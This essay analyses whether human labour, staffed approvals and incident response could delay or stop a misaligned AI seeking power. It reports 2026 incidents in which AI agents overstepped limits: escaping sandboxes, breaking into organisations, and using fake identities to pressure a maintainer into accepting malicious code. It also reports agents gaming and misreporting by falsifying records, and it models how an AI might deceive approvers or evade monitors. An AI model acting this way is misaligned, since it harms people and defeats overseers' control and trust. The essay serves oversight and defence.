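The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth dying in the same second. AI Impacts replies that the AI would probably lose as well, because people run the power stations and make the replacement parts. It estimates that a GPU lasts about five to seven years. Much of the knowledge needed to make a new one exists only in engineers' heads, so an AI that killed them would lose knowledge it needed to replace its chips.

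A powerful AI might learn to do all this work itself, but AI Impacts argues it couldn't be sure of success without testing every skill first. An AI that cared about the distant future would be taking an enormous risk by relying on a chip factory it had never tried to run. People would also notice the tests more easily than a hidden goal, because making chips or maintaining a power grid takes a lot of visible activity.

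But people might see no reason to stop the tests, just as they might welcome Kokotajlo's robot factories. Collier suggested that a chip factory that could run itself would be enormously valuable, and Cotra expects companies to work towards one. The AI could then practise every skill it needed with its owners' approval.

One commenter complained that the essay never tries to solve the AI's problems from the AI's point of view, and so overlooks obvious ways to reduce them. An AI could stockpile spare parts before it acted. Afterwards it could use robots to collect more from empty homes and data centres, and it wouldn't need to run as many copies of itself as before.

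A stock of chips could last a very long time if the AI kept most of them as spares. Suppose it has 100,000 chips, already installed in servers, but runs only 10,000 and replaces each one that fails with a spare. If 9% of the running chips fail each year, it loses 900 annually, and the 90,000 spares last 100 years. At a 30% failure rate, they last 30 years. The true figures would be lower, since equipment also deteriorates while switched off and other parts of the servers fail too. Still, the AI might have decades to learn how to make new chips. With no customers to satisfy, it could use simpler machines that would be much too slow for a commercial factory.

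Electricity would be a more urgent problem. Without staff, a power grid would probably fail within days or weeks, so the AI would need its own supply. Solar panels can last for decades, and a few robots might be able to connect them to a small group of servers. But today's robots break often, and their parts come from the human economy, which would have just collapsed. The outcome could depend on whether the first few robots could keep each other working, because if they all broke, the AI would have no way to fix even a broken cable, though it would still have plenty of chips.

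AI Impacts gives a strong reason for an AI with long-term goals to wait until it has reliable robots, but it doesn't prove that acting sooner would be fatal to the AI. That reason also wouldn't stop an AI that misjudges its own abilities or doesn't care whether it survives. AI Impacts acknowledges that some human murderers also kill themselves, though it thinks an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seek power.

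### What an AI would do with the people it needs

AI Impacts' argument is about an AI killing everyone. An AI that depends on people could still take power from them and keep them working by paying, deceiving or threatening them. Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while still needing people for important physical jobs. An AI's dependence on people therefore protects them better against extermination than against loss of control.

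AIs' need for human labour doesn't protect everyone equally. If AIs need 80 million workers, that is only about 1% of the world's population. Those workers need farmers, doctors and teachers for their children, so the AIs would have reason to keep many more people alive. But they might have no such reason to protect a country whose workers they could do without.

The people an AI needs could go on strike, and how much they could achieve depends on how soon the strike would disrupt the AI. If the engineers who run a power grid walked out, the AI might have to give in within days or find replacements at once. If everyone who makes chips walked out, the AI could keep running for years on the chips it had, and might use the time to train other workers or build better robots. Power engineers would therefore have far more leverage in a crisis, even though chip-makers have rarer skills.

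The number of workers an AI needs also matters. To control tens of millions of workers across the world, it would need something like a government, and many people would have a chance to resist or warn others. Cotra worries that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of willing helpers or coerced workers might be enough. Lee hopes people wouldn't put up with taking orders from an AI through an earpiece. Some would refuse, but governments have forced millions of people to work for years, so an AI might not need most of its workers to consent.

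Any protection people get from AIs' dependence on human labour will also shrink as companies automate more work, and people may not notice when it is gone. Cotra expects a period when robots do most of the physical work, people still do odd jobs throughout the industry, and nobody knows whether the AIs could manage without them. She wants researchers to map every stage of AI production and record which tasks people do, how many people the AIs need, and how quickly that number is falling. Governments could use the same map to decide which jobs people should keep doing. They might start with the controls of power stations and cooling systems, because workers there could affect an AI almost immediately by stopping work.

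## Can staffed institutions and locked doors resist persuasion and fraud?

Workers could stop an AI by refusing to help, but it could try to fool them. An AI that can't get through a locked door may be able to persuade the person with the key to open it. So a staffed step is a useful chokepoint only if the staff usually refuse, or if they take so long to agree that someone else notices the attempt.

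### How a staffed step slows an attacker

Suppose an attacker phones a clerk at a manufacturing company and, using a computer-generated imitation of the chief executive's voice, tells the clerk to send $2 million to a new supplier before lunch. If the clerk can make the payment alone, the attacker needs only a few minutes of conversation.

Ordinary precautions would make it much harder for an AI to obtain a payment by phoning a company's clerk and imitating the chief executive. The clerk could hang up and call the chief executive back on a number already in the company's records, so the attacker would have to control the phone line as well as imitate the voice. The bank could delay the first payment to every new supplier by two days. It could ask somebody from the company to visit a branch with a passport, which would force an AI to find a human accomplice, like the allies who rent servers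 in Karnofsky's story. And the company could require a second employee to release any payment the clerk enters, a simple form of multi-party authorisation.

Each precaution has a weakness. The call-back reaches the attacker if somebody has already changed the number in the records. An accomplice with a genuine passport may pass the identity check. The two-day wait helps only if somebody checks the payment during that time. In Schwartau's terms, the wait adds two days to the delay time and the call-back can cut the detection time to minutes, so they work much better together.

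In October 2026 several large American banks had to decide how to apply such precautions to AI agents. Some customers were giving agents their banking passwords. A bank's computers can't distinguish an agent that logs in this way from the customer, according to the National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026). JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup don't let outside agents log in, although customers can still allow approved services to read their balances. Charles Schwab said it was blocking 10 to 20 attempts a week by unauthorised agents to move clients' money. Bank of America wants a person to approve any money leaving an account, according to The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026).

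Human approval slows an agent only if the bank can tell that a human gave it. If the customer approves payments in an app that the agent also controls, the agent can approve them itself. A phone call to the customer would be better, but some agents have reportedly contacted bank call centres, so banks can't assume they're speaking to a person on the phone either. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* cautions that these reports don't establish widespread unauthorised transfers. The banks are mostly acting on a risk they foresee, so it's too early to know how well their restrictions work.

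### Two people at every nuclear weapon

The US military uses much stricter precautions for nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of a Department of Defense handbook, describes a two-person rule, under which at least two screened people must be present whenever anyone has authorised access to a weapon. Each must understand the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Before these people start, officials investigate their backgrounds, assess their health, check their qualifications and interview them, then re-evaluate them periodically. Under the US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), staff must report a violation if one person alone in a restricted zone merely had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon.

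Requiring two people to be present together at a weapon is stronger than collecting two signatures. An attacker can tell different stories to two managers who approve a request from separate offices, but two people standing beside the weapon hear the same story, and either can stop the other.

The weapon also has a safety switch that blocks the electricity needed for a detonation until the switch receives a particular pattern of pulses. The weapon can't store this pattern, so a person has to enter it. Many weapons also have coded locks. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) says these locks delay deliberate unauthorised attempts to set off the weapon. As at Sandia, the delay gives guards time to respond.

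The Air Force lets staff break the two-person rule when an emergency immediately threatens people's safety or the security of a weapon. This exception is sensible, since nobody should have to wait for a colleague during a fire. But an attacker might fake an emergency to get one person alone with a weapon. Staff therefore need a way to confirm an emergency without relying on computers that the attacker may control.

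The rule also does little when the person giving the order has been deceived. Only the President can order the use of American nuclear weapons, and missile crews need a code from outside before they can launch. If false warnings convinced the President that an attack had begun, the order would be genuine and the crews would have no reason to refuse it, however carefully they watched each other.

### What several approvers add

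Vermeer and Heitzenrater pointed out that an AI's attempt at persuasion may fail and may expose it, and that both risks grow if it has to win over several people. Besides multi-party authorisation, they suggest shared-secret schemes, in which several people each hold part of a key that works only when enough of them combine their parts.

Some invented numbers show how much this could help. Suppose four people must all approve before anyone can open a vault, and an AI has a 0.2 chance of winning over each of them. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all four give way is

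0.2⁴ = 0.0016,

or about one in 600.

Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that a single deception fools all four, such as a forged order from a director they trust. The AI's chance of success becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0016 ≈ 0.052,

or about 5.2%, which is more than thirty times as high. Adding a fifth approver would only bring it down to about 5.0%. Halving the chance of a shared deception would bring it down to about 2.7%. An organisation with four approvers should therefore worry less about finding a fifth than about whether the four have the same boss, read the same messages or rely on the same computer system.

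Who chooses the approvers also matters. If any four of twenty employees can open the vault, the AI can approach all twenty and needs to persuade only four. If it has the same 0.2 chance with each employee, and no single deception fools several of them, its chance of success is about 59%. Letting any four employees approve is convenient when people are on holiday, but it removes most of the protection that requiring four approvers seems to provide.

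An AI can also try many vaults. Suppose 500 sites each have four fixed approvers and no shared deception is possible. If what happens at each site is independent, the chance that at least one site fails is

1 − (1 − 0.0016)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55.

Even though each site is very likely to keep the AI out, the AI has about a 55% chance of getting into at least one of the 500. This matters if breaching a single site is enough, for example if they all store the same dangerous material.

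However, most of the AI's attempts would end in a refusal, and each refusal may raise an alarm. Suppose the AI tries one site at a time and gives up on a site as soon as somebody refuses. If half of these refusals lead to a report that puts every other site on guard, the chance that it gets into a site before the first report is

0.0016 / (0.0016 + 0.9984 × 0.5) ≈ 0.003,

or about 0.3%. The alarm has reduced a 55% chance to almost nothing.

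The AI could avoid much of this danger by approaching all 500 sites at once, which is easy for software that can run many copies of itself. It might then get its approval before anyone had read the first report. A waiting period would help, because if no vault could open until a day after the fourth approval, a report from one site would have a day to reach the others. The owners would also have to share reports, which companies may resist if they find the attempts embarrassing.

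### How persuasive AI already is

Nobody knows how often an AI could persuade a trained guard to break a rule, so the 0.2 could be far too high or too low. More than a decade ago, Yudkowsky played an AI trying to talk human gatekeepers into releasing it. Their job was to refuse, but he often succeeded, though not always. These were informal games with a person playing the AI, so they are weak evidence about real guards.

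Researchers have since run much larger experiments on easier kinds of persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and participants weren't told which kind of persuader they had. The table compares how far each kind moved participants' ratings, relative to a non-political chat with an AI.

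| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the proposals themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win £1,000. Before their second attempt, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching didn't produce a statistically clear improvement.

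Speed seems to explain most of the AI's advantage. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. A defender could impose similar limits. For example, a power station could accept unusual requests only on a one-page form and require staff to wait an hour before answering. The AI might still be as persuasive as a champion debater, but it could no longer overwhelm staff with the number of its arguments.

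The staff would also have to check what was on the form. In the experiments, persuasion depended more closely on the number of factual claims than on the number of accurate ones, and participants were largely unable to tell when a claim was false. Skilled staff may be better at spotting false claims about their own work, but the experiments didn't test this.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

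Persuading a guard to break a rule is very different from what these experiments tested. The participants had volunteered for a paid study, and changing their minds cost them at most £1. A guard has training, knows the rule, may lose a job or go to prison for breaking it, and can walk away from the conversation. But the AI in the experiments used information to persuade, while an attacker could also offer bribes, make threats or impersonate the guard's boss. The experiments may therefore underestimate some dangers and overestimate others.

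The AI's effect on participants' views had also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9, when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people from the first three experiments again five to ten months later. This would be a problem for an AI that needed an accomplice's help for months, unless it kept talking to them, but not for one that only needed somebody to open a door once.

An AI can spend longer than 14 minutes winning someone's trust. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, compared AI and human chat partners over seven days. Participants did what the AI partner asked 46% of the time, against 18% for the human partners, and trusted the AI more. If those were the chances of persuading each of the four independent approvers, an AI would persuade all four about 4.5% of the time and a person about 0.1%. Approving a dangerous request is very different from doing a favour for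 a friendly stranger, so these aren't estimates of the real risk. But they show how quickly the benefit of several approvers shrinks if an AI gets better at persuading each one.

Scanning messages for manipulation might not stop an AI from persuading staff. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. The model could change what people believed and did about public policy, finance and health, but how often it used manipulative tactics didn't consistently predict how well it succeeded. A filter that blocked the most obviously manipulative messages could therefore let the most effective ones through. The results also differed between countries and subjects, so a test about public policy in Britain may not predict how well bank staff in India would resist.

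### The software maintainer who refused

The closest real case so far happened by accident. In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times to test how well seven AI models could solve it. In 10 of those runs, agents took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

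In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. Anyone can read such a project's code and propose changes, but a human maintainer decides which ones to accept. The agent used several invented identities to press the maintainer to approve its change, but the maintainer refused.

One of the false identities posed as another person who supported the change, according to a passage from AISI's technical report quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. This tactic directly threatens multi-party authorisation, because if a project required two approvals and accepted them from any account, one agent could supply both. Organisations have to know that their approvers are different people, which is easy in a control room where everyone has met but much harder in an online project whose members may never meet.

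The refusal didn't end the attempt. When somebody challenged the agent publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. A burglar who is turned away by a guard risks arrest and may be recognised if he returns, but an online attacker may be able to come back as somebody else within minutes. The alarm in the 500-site example therefore works only if people can recognise the next attempt as part of the same attack.

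The unauthorised activity took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped every run within an hour. But detection may have taken up to three days, and until then, whether the code got into the project depended on the maintainer.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, mistakes in the instructions also made the exercise appear impossible to solve within the rules, but agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. AISI can't yet say how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and it has found no evidence of real-world harm.

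A single refusal does not show that maintainers can generally resist such pressure. At the invented success rate of 0.2, a maintainer would still refuse the AI four times in five. AISI says the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance. Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* that security specialists responded by warning against approvals that depend on one person's judgement.

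### When staff follow the AI's advice

Human review can also fail without anybody attacking it. Suppose an official reviews 200 recommendations from an AI every day and finds one mistake a week. After a few months, she may approve most of them without reading them. The office still requires a person to approve every decision, and its records show her approval, but the AI is now making most of the decisions.

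RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) describes work by policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux and mathematician Alvin Moon, who modelled how people's control over decisions could erode as they hand more of them to AI. A model can help explain how this might happen, but an office can't use it to measure how much its own staff have already handed over.

The danger is greater if several approvers use the same assistant. Suppose each of the four people guarding the vault follows its advice 90% of the time. If the assistant wrongly recommends opening the vault, the chance that all four follow it is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The AI wouldn't have to bribe or threaten anyone, and the four people would think they were checking each other even though none of them had checked the assistant's advice.

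Managers could test for this by occasionally inserting a wrong recommendation and seeing who catches it. They could also make staff write down their own decision before they see the AI's, or give two of the four approvers no AI advice. These checks use up time the AI was meant to save, so they are easier to justify for the few decisions that could cause a disaster than for every decision.

### When institutions remove the person

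The other way to lose a staffed step is to automate it deliberately. Suppose a company approves 1,000 payments a day and each takes an employee five minutes. That is about 83 hours of work a day, or ten to eleven full-time staff. If software approves 95% of the payments, one person can handle the rest in about four hours. The company saves around ten salaries, and its suppliers get their money sooner.

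In interviews described in PYMNTS's *Four Payments Executives Define Where Automation Still Needs Human Approval*, payments executives said they expect software to take over routine approvals while employees keep the unusual cases. The size of a payment, unfamiliar activity or conflicting information would help determine whether a person reviewed it.

Having people review only unusual payments works well against ordinary mistakes, but an attacker can try to look routine. If people review only payments above $10,000, an AI that wants to move $1 million can make 200 payments of $5,000. A daily limit on total payments from the account would catch this, as long as the AI couldn't change the limit. Without such a limit, the AI can move the money without waiting for a person, so the review no longer works as a physical chokepoint.

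Banks have already tried letting AI agents make payments. In March 2026, Santander and Mastercard completed a live payment by an agent within limits they had set, according to BankingNews' *Agentic Banking*, an article by a Romanian banker. Three months later, ING and its partners ran a similar test in the Netherlands but left the final approval to the customer. Both arrangements are technically possible, so banks and regulators can still choose how much to delegate.

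For now, some banks have a financial reason to keep a person involved. Customers of JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in accounts that pay no interest. If AI agents moved that money to better accounts, or forced the banks to pay 3% to keep it, the banks could lose as much as $47 billion a year, according to an estimate reported by The Paypers. JPMorgan plans to keep outside agents out until its own tools are ready. Such restrictions are less reassuring as a safeguard because the bank may have less reason to slow agents down if it finds a way to profit from them.

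Wells Fargo is shifting risk to customers who use agents. From 24 November 2026, its terms treat every transaction by a customer's agent as authorised by the customer, and the bank accepts no duty to monitor the agent, the National Law Review reports. This may make customers more careful about which agents they use, but it doesn't delay transfers, and changing who bears the loss wouldn't deter a misaligned AI.

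Government offices could lose their human checks in the same way. Companies complain about slow permits, and a council would save money and please them by letting software approve routine applications. But Lee's argument relied partly on officials wanting to meet whoever was building a large factory. If software approved the permit from the paperwork alone, an AI wouldn't need to find a person to send.

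## Would people notice and decide in time?

A locked door or a careful clerk might delay an AI for a week, but that helps only if somebody notices the attempt and acts within that week. Several incidents in 2026 give a rough idea of how long that takes. In each, AI agents that a company was training or testing did things on the internet that the company hadn't authorised.

### How long it took in 2026

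| Incident | Unauthorised activity | Developer's discovery | Disclosure | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's misconfigured tests | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | – |
| Australian Medicare statistics website (OpenAI) | 18 June | By 12 August | To the government on 10 September, to the public on 24 September | Website offline on 15 September |
| Hugging Face attack (OpenAI) | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 21 July | Began on 20 July; OpenAI shut down one more version of the models on 29 July |
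| OpenAI training run | 20 September | Within 15 minutes | By 26 September | About two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert |

Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during tests that should have kept them isolated, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The activity went back to April, so the public heard about it at least three months after it began.

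Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, noticed the attack on its systems before OpenAI did. It announced the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. After a security alert on 19 July, OpenAI's staff investigated and compared findings with Hugging Face. On 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, they realised that the attackers were probably OpenAI's own agents, which had escaped from a test of hacking ability.

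OpenAI had earlier chances to notice. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board to communicate with other agents, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to a hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use crashed a shared software service. The next day, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the service, and took it offline. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

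The detection time therefore depends on when the attack began. OpenAI took nine days to recognise it counting from 11 July, but nearly eight weeks counting from the end of May, even though people had seen some of the evidence at the start.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the attack for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack began less than three days after the first message on the main message board, and wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. The investigators don't know why so many runs ended then, but OpenAI hadn't noticed the attack and so wasn't trying to stop it.

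The Australian incident took much longer to contain. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics website belonging to Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, and read non-public files. OpenAI found out only because it reviewed billions of agent runs after the Hugging Face attack, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline based on government emails and text messages.

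About 55 days passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, and another 29 before it emailed Services Australia. The email then went unread for almost 36 hours in an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that staff checked this inbox once a day and that it often received hoaxes. Staff began testing OpenAI's claim after the weekend, confirmed it on 15 September and took the website offline that evening, about four days after they read the email. The Prime Minister's office learned of the incident four days later.

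OpenAI had wanted to finish its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account, but now says it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Waiting to get the facts right is understandable, but it could use up even a long delay. METR thinks a full investigation of an AI's misbehaviour could take weeks or months, The Decoder reports.

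OpenAI was much quicker on 20 September, when an agent in training got around its internet restrictions and questioned an outside chatbot. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, which left staff confused about whether to stop it. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

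The next table compares these three response times with the time an attacker might need. Each response time runs from the start of the unauthorised activity until somebody began to contain it, which was about 3 hours for the training run, 9 days for Hugging Face and 89 days for Medicare.

| What the attacker has to do | Time needed | 3-hour response | 9-day response | 89-day response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
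| Copy a terabyte of weights over a fast connection | 13 minutes | Too late | Too late | Too late |
| Take over AISI's simulated network, in a typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra | 15 hours | In time | Too late | Too late |
| Carry out a plan with 30 days of physical work | 30 days | In time | In time | Too late |
| Build a port, an airport and factories on an empty island | Years | In time | In time | In time |

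People were therefore fast enough to stop an attack that takes years, and usually one that takes a month. They could have stopped one that takes hours only if somebody had already been monitoring the right computers.

### Why a serious attack could take longer to stop

OpenAI owned the computers its agents ran on, so it could stop the agents as soon as it understood what they were doing. Even so, it took until 23 July to shut down the work using that family of models, and it found another version six days later. A company trying to stop stolen copies on other people's servers couldn't simply switch them off.

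The agents also weren't trying very hard to hide from people. Their goal was a good score on the hacking test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was behaving somewhat cautiously, according to Fortune (2026). An AI trying to take over a company would have much more reason to hide its actions.

Agents learned to falsify some records of their actions because they wrongly believed that the test's automatic scorer would read them. Wijk and colleagues found successful falsifications in about 7% of the records they evaluated, all on a small scale. The investigators had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. If an AI falsified its records more thoroughly, a similar investigation might take longer or reach the wrong conclusion.

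The table of incidents also leaves out anything nobody has discovered. Outsiders sometimes find what a company has missed or kept quiet. In September, researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on an almost abandoned German wiki. OpenAI then acknowledged that it hadn't publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Those posts were public, but an AI working inside a company's private network would leave outsiders much less to find.

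Detection may be getting faster, though. OpenAI now uses automated monitors to read its models' written reasoning as well as their actions. It says these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI made this estimate after it knew what to look for. Also, the staff who received the June alert decided not to stop the test.

### What officials did in a simulated AI attack

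A national emergency would involve many more people than a technician and a manager. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, the RAND exercise about a cyberattack, in which players act as the US President's senior national security advisers. Each game lasts two hours and is meant for 10 to 16 players. RAND ran it four times in 2025 with a total of 50 players, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts.

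The game begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks are happening around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, which is set about a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents are responsible. The agents have spread worldwide and begun to take control of factories, and their motives are unknown.

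The players chose very different responses depending on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks before the AI could spread. The United States would find it very hard to mobilise against China while asking for its help, so acting on a wrong guess in the first week could ruin the response needed in the second week.

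Players did identify some measures they would want no matter who was responsible for the attack, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. Physical chokepoints have an advantage here, because people can disconnect a building while they are still arguing about who is behind the attack, as long as they know which building to disconnect.

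The players often didn't know what to disconnect. In all four games, they questioned whether the United States could shut down vulnerable machines on a large scale. They wanted to target the riskiest ones, but had to start from the government's list of critical infrastructure sectors, which is far too general to identify the specific pumps or robots to unplug. The government would also need help from the companies that make and operate the machines, some of them abroad. In one game, players pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the communications they needed to ask for that help.

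They wanted a plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems, and said the United States had neither written one nor built the means to carry it out. Many thought an effective response might be almost impossible by the second turn because the AI had already spread so far.

The exercise is good evidence about what officials would need but weak evidence about how quickly they would act, because the players didn't have to live with the consequences of a bad decision. Real officials might also identify who was responsible sooner than the players did, or still have several conflicting answers after a month.

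### Why people who could act might wait

Officials and managers can have good reasons to hesitate. Suppose that shutting down a data centre costs $5 million and would prevent an attack that does $1 billion of damage. The shutdown is worthwhile if the chance that the attack is real is greater than

$5 million / $1 billion = 0.5%.

But if the data centre's owner would pay for only $10 million of the damage, the owner saves money by waiting until the chance is above 50%. A sensible owner could therefore wait much longer than is good for everyone else.

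False alarms make the decision harder. Suppose a company runs 10,000 AI tasks a day, and one task a year turns dangerous. If its monitor wrongly flags one harmless task in a thousand, the company gets about 3,650 false alerts a year and at most one real one, so each alert has about a 0.03% chance of being real. If the company shut down the whole site for every alert, it would spend more than $18 billion a year to prevent $1 billion of damage.

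A smaller response can make sense even when a full shutdown doesn't. If stopping only the flagged task costs $10,000, the company can do it after every alert for about $37 million a year. It could also take half an hour to check each alert. If the check ruled out 99% of the false ones, about 37 alerts would remain, each with nearly a 3% chance of being real, and the company could then justify shutting down the site each time. The check is worth doing unless the attacker can finish within that half hour.

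Alerts are especially hard to interpret when an AI is supposed to be doing something that looks suspicious. The agents that set off OpenAI's alert on 27 June were taking a hacking test, so signs of hacking weren't surprising. The staff on call may not have had enough information to tell whether the agents had gone beyond the test.

Someone in a company may have information that the people responsible for responding don't. OpenAI says that in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't realise that the agents had built a message board or why their messages mattered, although another team had seen some of this in May. In Australia, the cybersecurity staff investigated the email, several executives discussed whether to take the website offline, and a minister's office then had to brief other ministers. Each step was reasonable, but an attacker can use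 the time it takes for information to reach someone with the authority to act.

Officials may also worry about publicity. Three days after the Australian website went offline, a member of the minister's staff asked whether OpenAI was going to announce the incident. The agency's security chief said he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything without mutual consent, Information Age reports. This didn't delay the shutdown, but in an attack on many organisations, keeping quiet about one incident could leave the other organisations unprepared.

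A shutdown also costs more as people rely more on an AI. The Australian website held statistics that researchers used, and officials considered the incident low-impact, so taking it offline was a fairly easy decision. If hospitals and banks depended on the system, a shutdown might cost $500 million instead of $5 million. In the earlier example, a shutdown would then be worthwhile only if the chance of a real attack were above 50%, instead of 0.5%. Officials with the same evidence would have reason to wait longer, unless the hospitals and banks could keep working without the system.

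Companies do sometimes accept major disruption to their work. After the September incident, OpenAI paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all use of them with tools, until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested its systems further. By then it had already stopped the run and knew what had gone wrong. Managers would find it much harder to order such a pause based on one unexplained alert.

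### What permission in advance would change

Deciding beforehand what to do would remove some of this hesitation. Under the plan that OpenAI published in August, its monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying activity. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams can't then establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This makes pausing the default, whereas in June staff needed a reason to stop the test.

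If the rule had applied on 27 June, OpenAI might have discovered the agents' control of its software service about a week earlier. The rule wouldn't necessarily have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents responsible came from tests that began on 7 July. To prevent the attack, staff would also have had to keep the tests switched off until they understood what had happened. A rule about stopping an AI should therefore also cover who can restart it and what they must check first.

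The September incident happened 25 days after OpenAI published its plan. Staff still took two and a half hours to stop the run, because the automatic stop had failed and they weren't sure what to do. Advance permission saves time only if people know they have it and have practised using it when the equipment doesn't work.

It would have made even less difference to the Medicare incident. If Services Australia's cybersecurity staff had taken the website offline as soon as they read the email, they would have saved about four days out of 89. Nearly all the rest passed before OpenAI discovered the incident and reported it. To shorten that time, developers would have to monitor their agents while they run and send a warning before they have all the facts. Governments would also need somewhere to receive the warning at any hour, with staff who can quickly tell it from a hoax.

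Permission is easier to give for a small action that people can undo. For example, a data centre could let the technician on duty unplug the network for an hour whenever a monitor reports a large, unexplained transfer of model weights. Two senior managers would then have to decide whether to extend the disconnection, so a mistake by the technician would interrupt service for only an hour.

An attacker could exploit this rule by causing false alerts until the company relaxed it, or by sending the weights in pieces too small to trigger it. Staff would therefore need some freedom to act on other signs of trouble. They would also need protection from punishment for honest mistakes, or they might hesitate even when they had permission to act.

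Governments could start with the measures that RAND's players wanted regardless of who was to blame. A law might let a named official isolate a suspected data centre for 24 hours while investigators worked out who was behind the attack. The official would still depend on the owner for information about what was happening inside. Other governments might also misunderstand a sudden shutdown during a crisis. The players wanted the United States and China to set up a private channel in advance to coordinate their response to a rogue AI, and officials could also use it to explain a shutdown.

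Even an hour-long process is too slow for some attacks. OpenAI is working on tools that would end a test automatically if nobody answers an alert, and argues that safeguards have to "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves".

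## Harm that passes no chokepoint, and running essential services by hand

An AI whose only goal is to do damage may not need anything that people could withhold. The computers it attacks already have electricity, and so do the pumps, switches and robots they control. The owners of this equipment did the slow physical work years ago, when they installed it and connected it to a network.

### Damage that takes minutes

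Stealing data is the simplest case. It can take only minutes, and nothing anyone does afterwards makes the files secret again.

Deleting data can be even quicker. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson 2026), a paper for RAND, mentions recent cases in which AI agents that were supposed to be helping leaked sensitive information or wiped a company's code. Human attackers have destroyed data on purpose at the oil company Saudi Aramco and at Sony Pictures, among others.

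An AI could also disrupt payments without stealing money. A clerk can stop a theft by refusing to approve a transfer, but can't keep a payment network running after an intruder shuts it down.

An attacker can misuse machinery that is already on a network, without building or delivering anything. In 2007, the US government's Idaho National Laboratory destroyed a diesel generator with a simulated cyberattack, according to the Center for Infrastructure Protection and Homeland Security (2016).

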